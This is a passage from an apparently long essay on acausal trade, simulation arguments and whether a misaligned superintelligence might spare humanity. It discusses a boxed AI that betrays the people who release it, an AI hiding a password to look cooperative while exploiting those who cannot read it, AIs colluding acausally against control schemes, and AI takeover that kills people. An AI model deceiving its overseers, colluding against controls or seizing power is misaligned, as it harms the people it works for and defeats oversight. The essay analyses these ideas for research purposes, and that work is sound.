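These theorems show that mutual prediction need not go on forever, but they apply to programs that have each other's code, which distant civilizations lack. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, observes that even a causal decision theorist can use such programs, because reading a partner's code is an ordinary causal interaction. A civilization that can only guess at its partner's code can prove things only about its guess. *Payor's Lemma*, another LessWrong wiki entry, says the lemma might have a version for agents who are uncertain about each other, but that is still a hope.

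### The rock marked "cooperate"

DUPOC cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could win more by defecting, at no risk. A programmer could bring it closer to maximizing its winnings by having it also check, before cooperating, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

Nate Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, argues that an agent following a logical decision theory cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. Such an agent defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will "cooperate" regardless. Soares, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, thinks people forget this when they hope that a misaligned AI will treat humans well because it follows such a theory.

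He makes the same point with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which someone fills the opaque box with $1 million no matter what the agent does. She should then take both boxes. In the standard version, she should take only the opaque box even if the predictor is right just 50.05% of the time. So the prediction can be very poor, as long as the predictor's action depends on hers.

For a trade, each side's choice must depend on the other's. A partner has reason to help you only if your choice to help it depends on whether that particular partner really would help you. If you would help it regardless, or refuse regardless, it gains nothing by helping you.

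Soares applies this to an AI that wants only paperclips and is locked in a box. You hold the key, and you would like to release the AI in exchange for half of the reachable universe. You look over its code, don't fully understand it, and decide that there is a 50% chance it will keep its word. An expected quarter of the universe seems better than waiting for someone else's AI to escape, so you let it out. Much later, the AI considers whether to give you your half. It can see that you were guessing, and that you would have made the same guess about an AI that was going to betray you. Keeping your half gets it twice as many paperclips and has no downside, so you get nothing.

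A little algebra makes the condition precise. Let a be the probability that you release the AI if it is going to pay you a share s of the universe, and b the probability that you release it if it is going to betray you. Paying gives the AI an expected share of a × (1 − s), while betrayal gives it b. It therefore pays only if

b < a × (1 − s).

If you ask for half the universe in exchange for releasing an AI, it will keep the bargain only if planning to betray you would cut its chance of release by more than half. If you are only guessing what it will do, its chance of release is the same either way, so it will never give you your share.

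The condition concerns whether you would have decided differently about a particular AI if it had been going to betray you, so it doesn't help that people can usually tell good AIs from bad ones slightly better than chance. The AI has strong reason to make its intentions readable if it intends to keep its side of the bargain, but even more reason to look readable while planning to break it.

An AI could also hide something in a part of its mind that you don't understand. In Soares's example, the AI cooperates only with agents who can read it closely enough to discover that its password is "potato". An alien superintelligence finds the password, so the AI cooperates with it. You see a mind that looks mostly cooperative but miss the password, and the AI betrays you. The AI can therefore keep trading with those who can read it while exploiting everyone who can't.

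Other superintelligences might refuse to trade with an AI that had done this. Soares doubts that many would object on principle, and thinks those who did would have to offer the AI more than the half universe at stake. He is less sure what would happen if the hidden parts made the AI too hard for some of them to read, since it would then lose trading partners.

Even someone who could read the AI well enough would have to specify what she wanted in terms that fit the AI's own concepts, and a rival group's AI might offer the same partners a better deal. Soares argues that she would probably also know enough to build an AI that shared her values, and so wouldn't need to trade.

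### Asking for very little

The inequality also suggests that asking for less would make a bargain easier to secure. If s is one in a million, betrayal has to reduce the AI's chance of release by only one part in a million, and even a poor judge of minds might be accurate enough for that.

Soares considers a request for a single star system. A superintelligence would need about as much evidence as 75 coin tosses provide to be confident enough that you weren't looking in the right place. He thinks it could get that evidence, for example by scanning your brain or observing that you never noticed the password.

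In a comment on Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepts the argument for large shares of an AI's resources but not for small ones. He thinks misaligned AIs are somewhat likely to use between a millionth and a trillionth of their resources on what living humans want, because of trade or for other reasons. He adds that such an AI might still kill hundreds of millions of people while taking control. Soares allows that friendly aliens might buy records of human minds from the AI, or that branches of the world in which humanity survived might give up a little to help those in which it didn't. But he regards this as charity from the buyers, since the humans who lost control would have contributed nothing to the deal.

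The disagreement over small shares seems hard to settle, because the answer depends on how sure a superintelligence can be about a past human decision. Soares's argument is convincing for large shares.

### When only one side can read the other

Soares's example concerns an AI on Earth, but the condition also applies to distant partners. A superintelligence elsewhere may be able to predict what a civilization like ours would do. *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* suggests that traders would want to simulate worlds just like this one, to learn who gains power, what they value and whether they trade. Humans can't predict a superintelligence this way, so although the partner can make its help depend on our conduct, we can't make our conduct depend on what it will actually do.

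Wei Dai, who proposed an early form of updateless decision theory, discussed this with Eliezer Yudkowsky in the comments on the post. Dai recalled that Yudkowsky had once seemed to say that a human could cooperate with such an agent in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If so, humanity might build a misaligned AI and expect decent treatment in return. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't realized the conversation was about humans, and had been thinking of players who could simulate others faithfully and lacked only certain other abilities. Neither now defends the view that humans can cooperate in this way.

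Yet it is sometimes enough for only one party to be able to read the other. The agent in Newcomb's problem can't read the predictor, but she can still get $1 million because she is told the predictor's rule. A young civilization has no such information about a distant superintelligence. If the civilization helps because it guesses that superintelligences reward their helpers, it would have made the same guess about one that never rewards anybody. Each superintelligence could then accept the help and give nothing in return.

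This might work out better in at least two ways. First, young civilizations might correctly deduce how advanced minds generally behave, even if they can't inspect any one of them. Their willingness to help would then depend on that general behavior. A superintelligence whose choice was strong evidence about the choices of many others would have a reason to reward help, because if such minds didn't, young civilizations would know this and offer none. But a superintelligence that decided independently of the others could take the help without giving anything in return. The outcome therefore still depends on the main uncertainty in evidential cooperation, which is how closely the decisions of very different agents are linked.

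The other possibility is to postpone checking whether a partner would keep its side of the bargain. Neither party sees the other act, so they needn't act at the same time. A young civilization could plan for its descendants to do its part once they can tell which partners would have done theirs. Its inability to tell now would then do little harm, as long as it survives to have such descendants and they carry out the plan.

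### Trade barriers and the double decrease

Even agents who can predict each other may not want to trade. Armstrong invented Clippy and Stapley to prevent such trade. Some proposals for controlling AIs rely on making them work against one another and could fail if the AIs reach an acausal agreement.

His remedy is to change what the AIs value. Let X be the event that someone switches Clippy on, which is almost certain to happen. Clippy originally maximizes p, the number of paperclips. Armstrong replaces this with

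p′ = p − E(p | not X),

where the second term is the number of paperclips Clippy would expect to exist if nobody had switched it on. Stapley can't tell whether Clippy is running, so if it is a cooperator it makes ten paperclips either way. Cooperation is now worth about 10 − 10 = 0 to Clippy, while making its own paperclip is worth 1 − 0 = 1. With the same change to Stapley, both defect.

Armstrong admitted that acausal trade confused him, and he proved his result only for a symmetrical case based on similarity. But his example shows that an intelligent agent doesn't have to become an acausal trader, since its builders can give it values that make trade worthless to it. A civilization counting on trading partners should therefore expect fewer of them than there are superintelligences.

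Having fewer likely partners reduces trade by more than the missing partners' share, because those who remain also give less. *Acausal trade* (2017), a later series of posts by Armstrong, calls this the double decrease. Suppose there are two possible agents, and that an agent that has already given x units of value must give up x units of its own value for each further unit it gives. An agent that gives x units in total therefore gives up x²/2 units of its own value.

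If both agents certainly exist, each gives until it would lose a full unit by giving one more. It gives 1, loses 0.5 and receives 1. If each thinks the other exists only with probability q, a unit of reciprocal help is worth q, so each stops giving when it would lose q by giving another unit. It gives q, loses q²/2 and expects to receive q × q, for an expected net gain of q²/2.

| Probability that the partner exists (q) | Amount given | Cost | Expected amount received | Expected net gain |
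|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

When the partner is a tenth as likely to exist, the gain is a hundredth as large. Treutlein found a similar squared relationship in the model of evidential cooperation. The gain falls further when agents join only if they personally benefit, or when they have incompatible ideas of fairness.

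One reply is that there may be an enormous number of possible partners. If helping each one takes separate resources, a hundred partners that each have a 10% chance of existing are worth as much as ten that certainly exist. This works if a civilization can work out what those partners want and they can guess that something like it exists. If its values are very unusual, perhaps none of them will have thought to include it.

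The double decrease also disappears if everyone follows the deal they would have made before knowing who would exist. Armstrong imagines the agents as disembodied souls negotiating before the universe begins. If both are equally likely to exist, they agree that whoever exists will give a full unit. When q is 0.1, each soul expects to gain 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which is a tenth of what it would gain if both were certain to exist, instead of a hundredth.

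But an agent that already exists would be giving up 0.5 for an expected return of 0.1. Armstrong (2017), in another post in the *Acausal trade* series, compares this to buying insurance against never existing, which an agent can only buy once it exists and no longer needs it. An agent can gain by becoming one that does well in Newcomb problems it will face later, but not by honouring a deal that was only useful to it before it existed. Armstrong makes exceptions for an agent that might be a simulation in the original negotiation, and for a universe in which many others enforce the deal. A thoroughly updateless agent might honour the deal anyway, but Armstrong sees no reason for other agents to become that updateless.

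### Dividing the gains

Clippy and Stapley have only one sensible deal available. Real partners would have many and would disagree about which is best. DiGiovanni thinks writers on this subject often miss this difference between a prisoner's dilemma and bargaining. Both players in a prisoner's dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and conditional policies are enough for them to cooperate. In bargaining, each side could insist on a different deal, and proofs about each other's code don't settle which one they choose.

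A popular answer is to ask for a fair share and to reject unfair offers just often enough that your partner gains nothing by making them. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, you consider 50 each to be fair, and your partner demands 60. If you accept with 80% probability, your partner can expect 48, less than it would have received by asking for 50.

DiGiovanni objects that this protects you only from partners who choose their demands in response to your policy. A partner that has already settled on 60 will still demand 60, so you get 40 units four times out of five and nothing otherwise. You also can't assume that your fairness is evidence of your partner's, because even two agents with the same decision theory may describe the problem differently or start from different beliefs about whom they are likely to meet.

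Yudkowsky suggests a way to make such failures less severe. If the two sides disagree about what is fair, each works down a list of fallback deals that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side, until the lists meet. The result is wasteful but better than no deal, and neither side gains by exaggerating its idea of fairness. DiGiovanni replies that a side that expects the other to give way may refuse to take part. Because the procedure makes disagreement less harmful, the other side might demand more. A promise not to do so would help but would be hard to verify.

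DiGiovanni still expects most demands to be fair, since more agents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. DiGiovanni also thinks intelligent agents will probably avoid disastrous conflict, but doubts that anyone can be confident of this.

### Threats

An agent that can make conditional offers can also make conditional threats. A trade leaves both sides better off than if they had never dealt with each other, whereas a threat works by making one side worse off unless it complies.

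Soares argues that agents who follow a logical decision theory will refuse to give in to threats, because a policy of giving in invites more of them. Carrying out a threat uses resources and achieves nothing against someone whose behavior it doesn't change. He strongly suspects, but doesn't prove, that refusing remains the best policy against agents who really would carry out their threats.

The dependence condition is reassuring for humans. A person who vaguely imagines a hostile mind somewhere can't predict what it would actually do, so she can't make her conduct depend on its behavior. It therefore has nothing to gain by threatening her, and she can reasonably ignore the idea. It is less clear whether advanced minds that can model one another in detail can ignore such threats.

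### Racing to commit first

Committing before the other side does can be an advantage in bargaining. If you have irrevocably demanded most of the gains, a partner who can predict this may do best to accept what is left. But the partner can reason the same way and try to commit first. Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem in 2019.

Between civilizations that never meet, committing "first" means committing without taking the other side's demand into account, since it can't mean committing at an earlier date. Each side would like the other to respond to its demand, so it has an incentive not to find out what the other is demanding.

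Suppose two civilizations can each make a modest or a greedy demand. If both are modest, each gets 5 units. If only one is greedy, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both are greedy, neither gets anything. If s is the probability that the other side is modest, a greedy demand has an expected value of 8s and a modest one has an expected value of 5s + 2(1 − s), or 3s + 2. The greedy demand therefore has the higher expected value whenever s is above 0.4. Two civilizations that each think there is an even chance that the other will be modest will both be greedy and get nothing.

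Some writers hope that updatelessness solves this, since an agent that follows the policy that looked best earlier needn't hurry to commit. DiGiovanni agrees that updatelessness prevents careless commitments, such as committing before thinking of an obvious compromise. But two updateless agents who ignore each other's demands are still playing the game just described, and they may start with different estimates of s.

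A commenter on DiGiovanni's post replied that superintelligent AIs will be able to solve these technical problems and strongly motivated to do so. DiGiovanni accepts that humans can leave some of these problems for later, but points out that AIs may face high-stakes bargaining before they are superintelligent. AIs that are good at other kinds of reasoning may still handle commitment races badly, and their developers might lock in bad commitments before anyone understands the problem.

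## Could simulators see how we behave and reward it?

A distant civilization would have to infer how we behave, but anyone running a simulation of our world could observe it directly. People usually take this possibility seriously because of the simulation argument. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) argues that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations like ours survive long enough to run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none of those that survive want to, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in a simulation. The argument assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. On that assumption, Bostrom estimates that a computer with the mass of a large planet could simulate all of human mental history using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second, so even a few interested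 civilizations could run an enormous number of simulations. If f is the fraction of civilizations that run them and N is the average number each of these runs, then the simulated fraction of people like us is fN/(fN + 1). Suppose one civilization in 10,000 runs simulations, and each of these runs a million. Then fN is 100, and about 99% of people like us are simulated. Someone with no evidence about whether she is simulated should be about 99% confident that she is.

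Bostrom points out that simulators could track what everyone in the simulation believed at every moment. If someone noticed a flaw, the simulators could edit her memory or go back a few seconds and try again. Unlike a distant trading partner, they wouldn't have to predict our conduct, because they could observe it and then respond. Our conduct would cause any such reward, so even a causal decision theorist has a reason to care about it if she thinks she may be simulated. But we can't observe the simulators, and we don't know whether they exist or what they would reward.

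### From deterrence to payment

Most writing on this subject is about the behavior of a misaligned AI that has taken over, and how humans hope to benefit from it. In 2007 Rolf Nelson asked how people might influence a rogue AI they have no power over. Nelson suggested convincing it that it might be in a simulation run by a powerful friend of theirs, who would reward it for treating them well and punish it for treating them badly.

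Nelson gave an example with two programmers. Alice can build a friendly AI, while Bob will build a rogue one by mistake, but nobody can tell in advance which of them is competent. They announce that any friendly AI they build will simulate the rogue AI the other would have built, show it exactly what it would have seen, and shut it down unless it leaves people free. Then they toss a coin to decide who builds the AI. If a rogue AI finds itself in control of the world, either Bob won the toss, or Alice won and her AI is running the simulation. Nelson supposed that the rogue AI would lose 0.1% of its reward by leaving people free, so it should leave them free if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is in the simulation.

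The philosopher Adam Elga had already described a human version. Dr Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him. The duplicate believes he is Dr Evil and will be tortured unless he surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr Evil should surrender, since he might be the duplicate. *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a post on Nelson's blog, notes that Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion and suggests that he would probably not surrender in that position.

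Bostrom called this idea "anthropic capture" in *Superintelligence* (2014). As the reading guide *Superintelligence 13* summarizes it, an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation tries to behave in ways the simulators will reward. Bostrom listed this as a way to limit what an AI can do, alongside physical confinement and tripwires that shut it down.

Punishment was a weak point in the early versions, because an advanced agent may have a policy of ignoring threats. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) relies on rewards instead. Suppose humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values and settles a large part of the universe. It then uses a small fraction of its resources to simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations have to be good enough to fool an AI that can only just take over its world and has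 not yet built anything much smarter than itself.

When an AI takes over in one of these simulations, the survivors watch what it does. To earn the reward, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, otherwise leave people alone, and alter its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must make this change before trying to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it meets these conditions, the survivors reveal themselves and give it ten real planets to use more or less as it likes. If it doesn't, it gets at most a computer to run on.

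### The AI's choice and the survivors' bill

An AI that has just taken over doesn't know whether it is in one of these simulations. Suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible and values only real planets. If it is in the real world, sparing the people costs it one planet, namely Earth. If it is in a simulation, sparing them gains it ten. Let p be the probability that it is being simulated by such survivors. Sparing people is then the better choice if

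10p > 1 − p,

which means that p must be above 1/11, or about 9%. The ten planets are only an illustration. A reward of R planets would lower the threshold to 1/(R + 1).

How high p is depends on how many civilizations survive and what they do afterwards. Let a be the fraction that survive and n the number of simulations that each survivor runs, and suppose that an AI takes over all the others. For every real civilization there are then 1 − a real takeovers and a × n simulated ones, so the condition becomes

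10 × a × n > 1 − a.

If one civilization in ten survives, one simulation per survivor is just enough, since 1 is greater than 0.9. But if one in a million survives, each survivor has to run about 100,000 simulations and hand out about a million planets.

The left-hand side of this condition is also the number of planets the survivors give away, and the right-hand side is the number of Earths they save. So the survivors always have to give up more planets than they save. Matolcsi accepts this, and says that people in lucky worlds are giving up planets to rescue people in unlucky ones and that the AI isn't being tricked, despite the post's title. Someone who wants to maximize total good in the universe would probably refuse, because she could fill the ten planets with happy people instead. Matolcsi would make the trade anyway, out of the ordinary wish that friends and their children not be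 killed.

An AI that maximizes its expected number of planets wouldn't care whether survivors ran a million simulations with ten planets each or one simulation with ten million. Matolcsi prefers many simulations because the first AI to take over might not reason this way. It might ignore acausal trade but still respond to the thought that it is probably in a simulation.

The AI might also lose more than one planet by sparing people. It might want to turn all of Earth into a factory for space probes, and working around the inhabitants would slow it down. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or roughly one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. If expanding alien civilizations are also competing for space, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million. That is far more than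 ten planets but still a tiny part of what the survivors would own. One commenter on the post thinks the loss is greater, because leaving people alive also raises the risk that someone builds a rival AI.

The bargain offers little protection during the takeover. Matolcsi would deduct planets for each person killed, but an AI racing to seize control would accept losing a few planets for a better chance at the universe. It might also dismiss the idea of simulators. Matolcsi also thinks the survivors should never create a being that will not eventually be glad to exist, so an incurably miserable AI could infer that it was in the real world and free to kill everyone.

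### Is survival already settled?

Soares rejected this kind of scheme before Matolcsi wrote about it. One objection is that survivors may be too rare to provide the reward. Someone who gives humanity a 50% chance of survival may only be unsure whether the problem is easy enough for a civilization like ours to solve, which doesn't imply that humanity survives in half the branches of the quantum multiverse. If the problem is too hard, we fail in nearly every branch that starts from the present.

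If we needed 75 separate strokes of luck to survive, each with even odds, survivors would make up 2^−75 of the branches, or about 1 in 38 billion trillion. That is roughly one over the number of stars a civilization could ever reach, so the survivors could trade away everything they had and barely get back a single star. Soares later explained that 2^−75 was the point at which survivors could no longer get back even one star, not an estimate of our chances.

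Matolcsi replies that we needn't count only branches that split off today. An AI could just as well be in a simulation run by a human civilization that diverged from ours 200 years ago, or by another species that had the same worry and survived. A commenter pointed to Soares's own career in AI safety, which Soares presumably thinks lowers the risk of disaster by at least 1 part in 10 billion. But Soares's birth depended on small chance events a few decades ago. If such small events can change the risk by that much, then survivors among the branches that split off around that time can't be anywhere near as rare as 2^−75.

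Soares agrees that 75 lucky events would very probably be enough if they could begin fifty years ago, since they could change who was born. But an earlier split makes rescue less likely in another way. People in branches that split off recently would see us as near-copies of themselves and want to save us, but if we are doomed, nearly all of them are too. Branches that split off long ago contain more survivors, but those survivors have far more doomed populations to choose from and less reason to care about ours.

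The resources an AI loses through delay matter here as well. Survivors can keep their side of the bargain only if the fraction of civilizations that survive is larger than the fraction of its resources that an AI gives up by sparing people. If 1 in 10 billion civilizations survive, the survivors can easily provide one planet per lost civilization. But if an AI that spares people loses one part in 100 million of everything it can reach, the survivors would need about a hundred times more than they own to compensate for the loss.

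Another reply is that civilizations can value the trade before anyone knows who survives. Matolcsi suggests that a civilization still unsure of its own competence could resolve to rescue less competent ones if it survives, in the hope that more competent civilizations resolve to do the same for it. Suppose the best estimate beforehand is that a civilization like ours has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving. A partner who trades on those odds would value our promise at a tenth of what we would own if we survived, even if a better-informed observer could see that we were certain to fail. Soares expects that we would have to promise a lot for such insurance, because whatever makes the problem too hard for us probably makes it too hard for many of the others. The reply also assumes that survivors honour a deal they no longer need, which is a problem for every bargain made before the outcome is known.

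I doubt 2^−75 is right for branches that split off decades ago, but survival could be far more common than that and still be too rare to justify a long delay.

### Too many goals and too many bidders

Soares also objects that survivors wouldn't know whom to compensate. If 1% of branches survive, perhaps another 1% contain AIs that make paperclips, another 1% contain AIs that build giant gold obelisks, and so on through a very long list. The survivors would have to divide the resources they give among all of these AIs.

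Matolcsi answers that the survivors don't need to identify any particular AI. They can simulate the development of many civilizations and reward whatever AI emerges with something it wants. Obelisk builders would then be about as common among the simulated AIs as among the real ones, so each obelisk builder would have the same odds of being simulated as each paperclip maker. If the survivors split the rewards among many goals, they also have proportionally fewer real AIs to persuade with each reward.

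Soares then argued that the survivors' guesses would be too broad. If gas starts out compressed in one corner of a box and spreads, it is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of its particles much later, but very hard to describe one that could really have come from that corner. Similarly, most of the civilizations that survivors imagined might never have existed anywhere, and the rewards would go to AIs with no real counterparts. Matolcsi replied that a young AI would be no better than the survivors at telling which histories were real. The survivors could also wait for life to evolve naturally in their territory and step in just as it was about to launch a misaligned AI.

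The two discussed this privately while negotiating a bet, and Soares conceded the point. Soares still thinks the simulation is unnecessary, since survivors who found such a planet could reveal themselves and buy its inhabitants from the AI. On this view, the hope is to be sold to aliens, some of whom might be kind, and Soares expects the result to be "weird rather than nice".

A commenter pointed out that an AI that had won could also run simulations, and reward young AIs in them for ignoring humans. If AIs win far more often than humans do, they could run far more of these simulations. Matolcsi replies that the reward takes more resources than the simulations. Some humans would give up several planets to save one Earth, but an AI that only wants more planets would end up with fewer if it matched that offer.

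### Would the survivors pay?

Soares also doubts that survivors would want to spend their resources this way. One large universe may be more than twice as good as two small ones, because people can enjoy things together that they can't enjoy apart. Another commenter wondered why survivors wouldn't recreate the lost Earths in their own territory, which would be much easier than bargaining for them.

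Matolcsi thinks a few people disagreeing would be enough. If eight billion people divided the reachable universe equally, any 80 would together own one part in 100 million, which is Matolcsi's upper estimate of how much a year's delay would lose. They would need more if survival were unlikely, but they wouldn't need anyone else's permission unless the future had become so uniform that no minority could act on its own values. This seems to be the weakest of Soares's objections. People already give money to causes that most others ignore, and it would take remarkable agreement for nobody to do so when such a small share was needed.

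### Might humans be the ones being tested?

In the simulations Matolcsi proposes, the AI is being tested and the humans are there to make the test convincing. Matolcsi would prefer that willing actors or unconscious replicas play the humans, so that nobody suffers. A person who knows she is conscious therefore has weak evidence, which the AI lacks, that she isn't in such a simulation. The evidence is weak because the simulators might have decided to create conscious people and compensate them with a pleasant afterlife.

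Other simulators might be more interested in us. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* suggests that simulations could help researchers study catastrophic risks and how to reduce them, how values change over time, and why we see no sign of aliens. Each would be a reason to simulate a civilization in its acute risk period. But such researchers would probably want to see what people do when they aren't trying to impress anyone. If the subjects behaved well only because they hoped for a reward, the results would reveal little about civilizations without that hope. So the chance that we are in a research simulation gives us little reason to behave differently.

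Simulators looking for trading partners would care whether we are the kind of civilization that cooperates. But if we are in one of their simulations, they might use what they learn to decide how to treat the real civilization we resemble, and give us nothing.

We also don't know which conduct simulators would reward. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares asks why they would reward an AI for being kind to humans, when they could as easily reward it for pursuing its own goals well or for filling the universe with corkscrews. For every simulator that rewards some act, we can imagine another that rewards the opposite. If we have no reason to think one more likely than the other, the expected rewards cancel out and we should do what we would have done anyway.

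Even partial cancellation can change the AI's decision. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 20% chance that its simulators would give it ten planets for sparing people, a 15% chance that they would give it ten for killing them, and a 65% chance that it is in the real world. Sparing people is worth 2 planets in expectation. Killing them is worth 2.15, with 1.5 from the hostile simulators and 0.65 from keeping the real Earth. The AI therefore kills them, even though 20% is well above the threshold of 1/11.

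Matolcsi thinks an AI has good reason to expect friendly simulators. The people most likely to simulate Earth just before a takeover are the descendants of Earth or somewhere like it, and those who survived with their values intact have at least as much reason to run such simulations as a victorious AI. This is plausible for the AI, which can read what people say they would reward, but humans have no comparable message from anyone who might be simulating them.

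Matolcsi guesses that simulators want ordinary moral behavior from humans. People might also be especially kind to the AIs they build, since the descendants of those AIs could be running the simulation, but Matolcsi thinks we already have obligations to the AIs we build. He is unconvinced by the objection that we should ignore simulators because we can affect a whole universe if our world is real and perhaps only a few planets if it isn't. The simulators' universe could be so much larger than ours that even a tiny share of it would be worth more. Neither argument supports any particular conduct that a decent civilization wouldn't already have reason to choose.

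### Does a promise made today count?

Matolcsi wrote the post partly for a future AI to read, and promises in it to help pay for the simulations. *Message to Any Future AI* addresses such an AI more directly and argues that the AI is probably in a simulation testing its benevolence. Neither document helps an AI tell whether it is in a simulation, since a good simulation of our time would contain both, but they could affect its estimate of how many simulations there are. If people here, unsure of their own survival, want to reward merciful AIs, people in similar civilizations probably do too, and some of those civilizations survive.

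Let k be the probability that survivors do what people like Matolcsi promised. The AI should spare people if 10 × a × n × k > 1 − a. If one civilization in ten survives (a = 0.1) and each plans two simulations (n = 2), k has to be above 0.45. A promise that raised the AI's estimate of k from 0.4 to 0.5 would change its decision.

Several commenters doubted that a promise could do this. One compared it to a child vowing to spend all the money he ever earns on comic books, which the adult will ignore. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well keep a childhood promise to spend one part in 100 million of his money that way. The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that people who have everything they need may care more about each remaining planet than a rich adult cares about a few coins. Someone else argued that a young AI wouldn't know whether survivors would keep their word either, so it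 would put the chance at about 50% and still spare people.

Matolcsi favors promising now because people may no longer feel the fear that makes the bargain attractive once they are safe. A million years from now, ten planets may seem a lot to give up to rescue strangers. But another commenter warned against binding commitments, because acausal trade might turn out to be dangerous in ways nobody yet understands, and suggested promising only to think carefully about the scheme later. Matolcsi worried that this would let a comfortable future self reason its way out of keeping the promise, and proposed, as a compromise, going ahead unless serious new drawbacks appear or the trade-offs turn out very different from how they looked in 2024.

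Nelson's blog had proposed a promise that leaves even more to be decided later. Under the "Open Promise", people would commit to asking a friendly superintelligence, once they had one, which promise would have been best to make beforehand, and then to keeping that promise. It could require no more than about 1 part in 100,000 of their resources and nothing they considered clearly unethical. Apart from making the Open Promise, they would not have to do anything until the danger had passed.

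## What would distant civilizations want a civilization like ours to do?

A civilization that wants to help distant strangers has to guess what they value, because it can't ask them. It also can't consider them one at a time, because there may be an enormous number of them and something made to suit one would mean nothing to nearly all the others.

A civilization like ours does better to provide things that many distant civilizations value, even if only mildly, than things that only a few prize. Suppose, for illustration, that the civilizations that might help us have 1,000 equally common sets of values. Something worth 1 unit under only one set has a total value of 1 unit, while something worth a tenth of a unit under each of 300 sets has a total value of 30.

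Chi and Aldred think it nearly impossible for present-day humans to work out exactly what an alien civilization values, but they consider broad guesses fairly safe. For example, agents who think about ECL probably prefer more resources to fewer, so they would welcome more opportunities to trade.

### A map of possible civilizations

In *A sketch of acausal trade in practice*, Ngo (2023) imagines how a much later humanity, spread across many galaxies, might improve on such guesses. It would develop a science of how civilizations change, which Ngo calls psychohistory. At first the only data would be our own history, but simulations and encounters with aliens could provide more. Our descendants would then group possible civilizations into clusters, mainly by what they value and whether they are willing and able to cooperate acausally, and look for deals that whole clusters would make if they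 could talk. For instance, a cluster of individualist civilizations might become a little more collectivist in exchange for a collectivist cluster becoming a little more individualist.

Each member of a cluster would have very specific values but could trade only in broad ones. Ngo's candidates for these broad values are pleasant experiences, relief from unpleasant ones, individual rights, knowledge, justice or fairness, equality or diversity, the preservation of a civilization's heritage, the long survival of civilizations, and beauty, though tastes in beauty may vary too much for it to be useful in trade.

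Suppose civilizations nearly always end up in one of two states. In one, people live happily in virtual worlds that they believe are real. In the other, people pursue the truth above all else, and many lead austere, unhappy lives. The leaders of the happy civilization could let people understand the world around them without making them much less happy. They have no reason of their own to do this, but doing so would be a good bargain if the truth-seekers made a similar concession.

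The best trading partners are moderately different from us. Very similar civilizations already do most of what we would ask of them, while very different ones may be too alien to trade with. Ngo considers an Earth where the Industrial Revolution began in China and whose people might want us to preserve Confucian teachings. We could guess their wishes in some detail, but we would gain little from the trade, because people who hold traditional Chinese values already have considerable power on our Earth and have presumably secured the easiest gains.

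The values of likely partners may also be easier to guess than those of civilizations in general. A civilization that cares about places it will never see is more likely to care about happiness and suffering than about the traditional family. Chi and Aldred make this point but add that the argument is weaker if many partners are misaligned AIs, whose goals might vary much more.

Ngo's method requires other civilizations to draw roughly the same map. A commenter on the post doubted that real agents could coordinate even then. Ideal versions of functional decision theory require more computation than any real agent has, so each agent must use its own approximations. Two agents are unlikely to choose exactly the same approximations unless they are copies, and copies have the same values and so have nothing to trade. The objection is strong if agents must match exactly, but much weaker if a loose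 resemblance between their decisions is enough, as evidential decision theory allows.

### Norms in place of deals

Critch, who proved some of the results about programs that read each other's code, thinks people pay too much attention to trades between two particular civilizations. A civilization that produces something widely valued can expect many others to reward it at the same time. It can also influence what the others value or tolerate, for example by refusing certain kinds of trade. Critch therefore describes an acausal society as well as an acausal economy, and calls the standards such a society might settle on "acausal normalcy".

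A civilization finds these standards by asking which rules would win the support of others asking the same question. This sounds circular, but the definition of a trustworthy group in Payor's lemma sounds circular too, and a short proof leads from it to cooperation. Critch thinks that moral philosophers have long been doing something like this, very approximately, and that the results should look familiar. Likely norms include honesty, nonviolence and charity.

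Critch's main candidate is respect for boundaries, which means not crossing them without the consent of whoever is on the other side. A boundary can be a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a firewall or a national border. Most people find a boundary rule like "get my consent before entering my home" more important than a rule like "copy this season's fashions", which doesn't involve boundaries. By this principle, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth, and a civilization that can't reach us should get it "in some fashion" before filling our surroundings with copies of itself.

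Critch postpones most of the argument for this choice but gives one reason. Boundaries such as skins and fences exist whatever anyone thinks of them, so reasoners with very different values can all notice them and expect others to notice them too. That explains why the rule would occur to many civilizations, but not why they would adopt it, since it's possible to notice a boundary without respecting it, as a predator does with its prey's skin.

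In a comment, Wei Dai asked why civilizations would settle on norms when they could combine their values into a single goal and pursue that. Critch replied that combining values also involves boundaries, because the parties must decide how much weight each gets and what to do about a member that has exaggerated its preferences to get more weight. Dai also suggested that most of the acausal economy might consist of misaligned AIs that other civilizations created by accident, which would make its norms even harder to guess. Another commenter expected aggressive expanders to dominate the acausal economy because they would end up with most of the resources.

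Critch doesn't expect AIs to discover and obey these norms automatically, and so doesn't regard them as a solution to AI safety. But Critch sees no danger that the norms would require a species to give up its survival, because most species that exist want to exist and would hardly support a rule against it.

### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) approaches the question from the perspective of powerful beings. He uses the term "cosmic host" for whatever beings have preferences that dominate at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilizations, superintelligences, simulators or gods, and they might be united or at odds.

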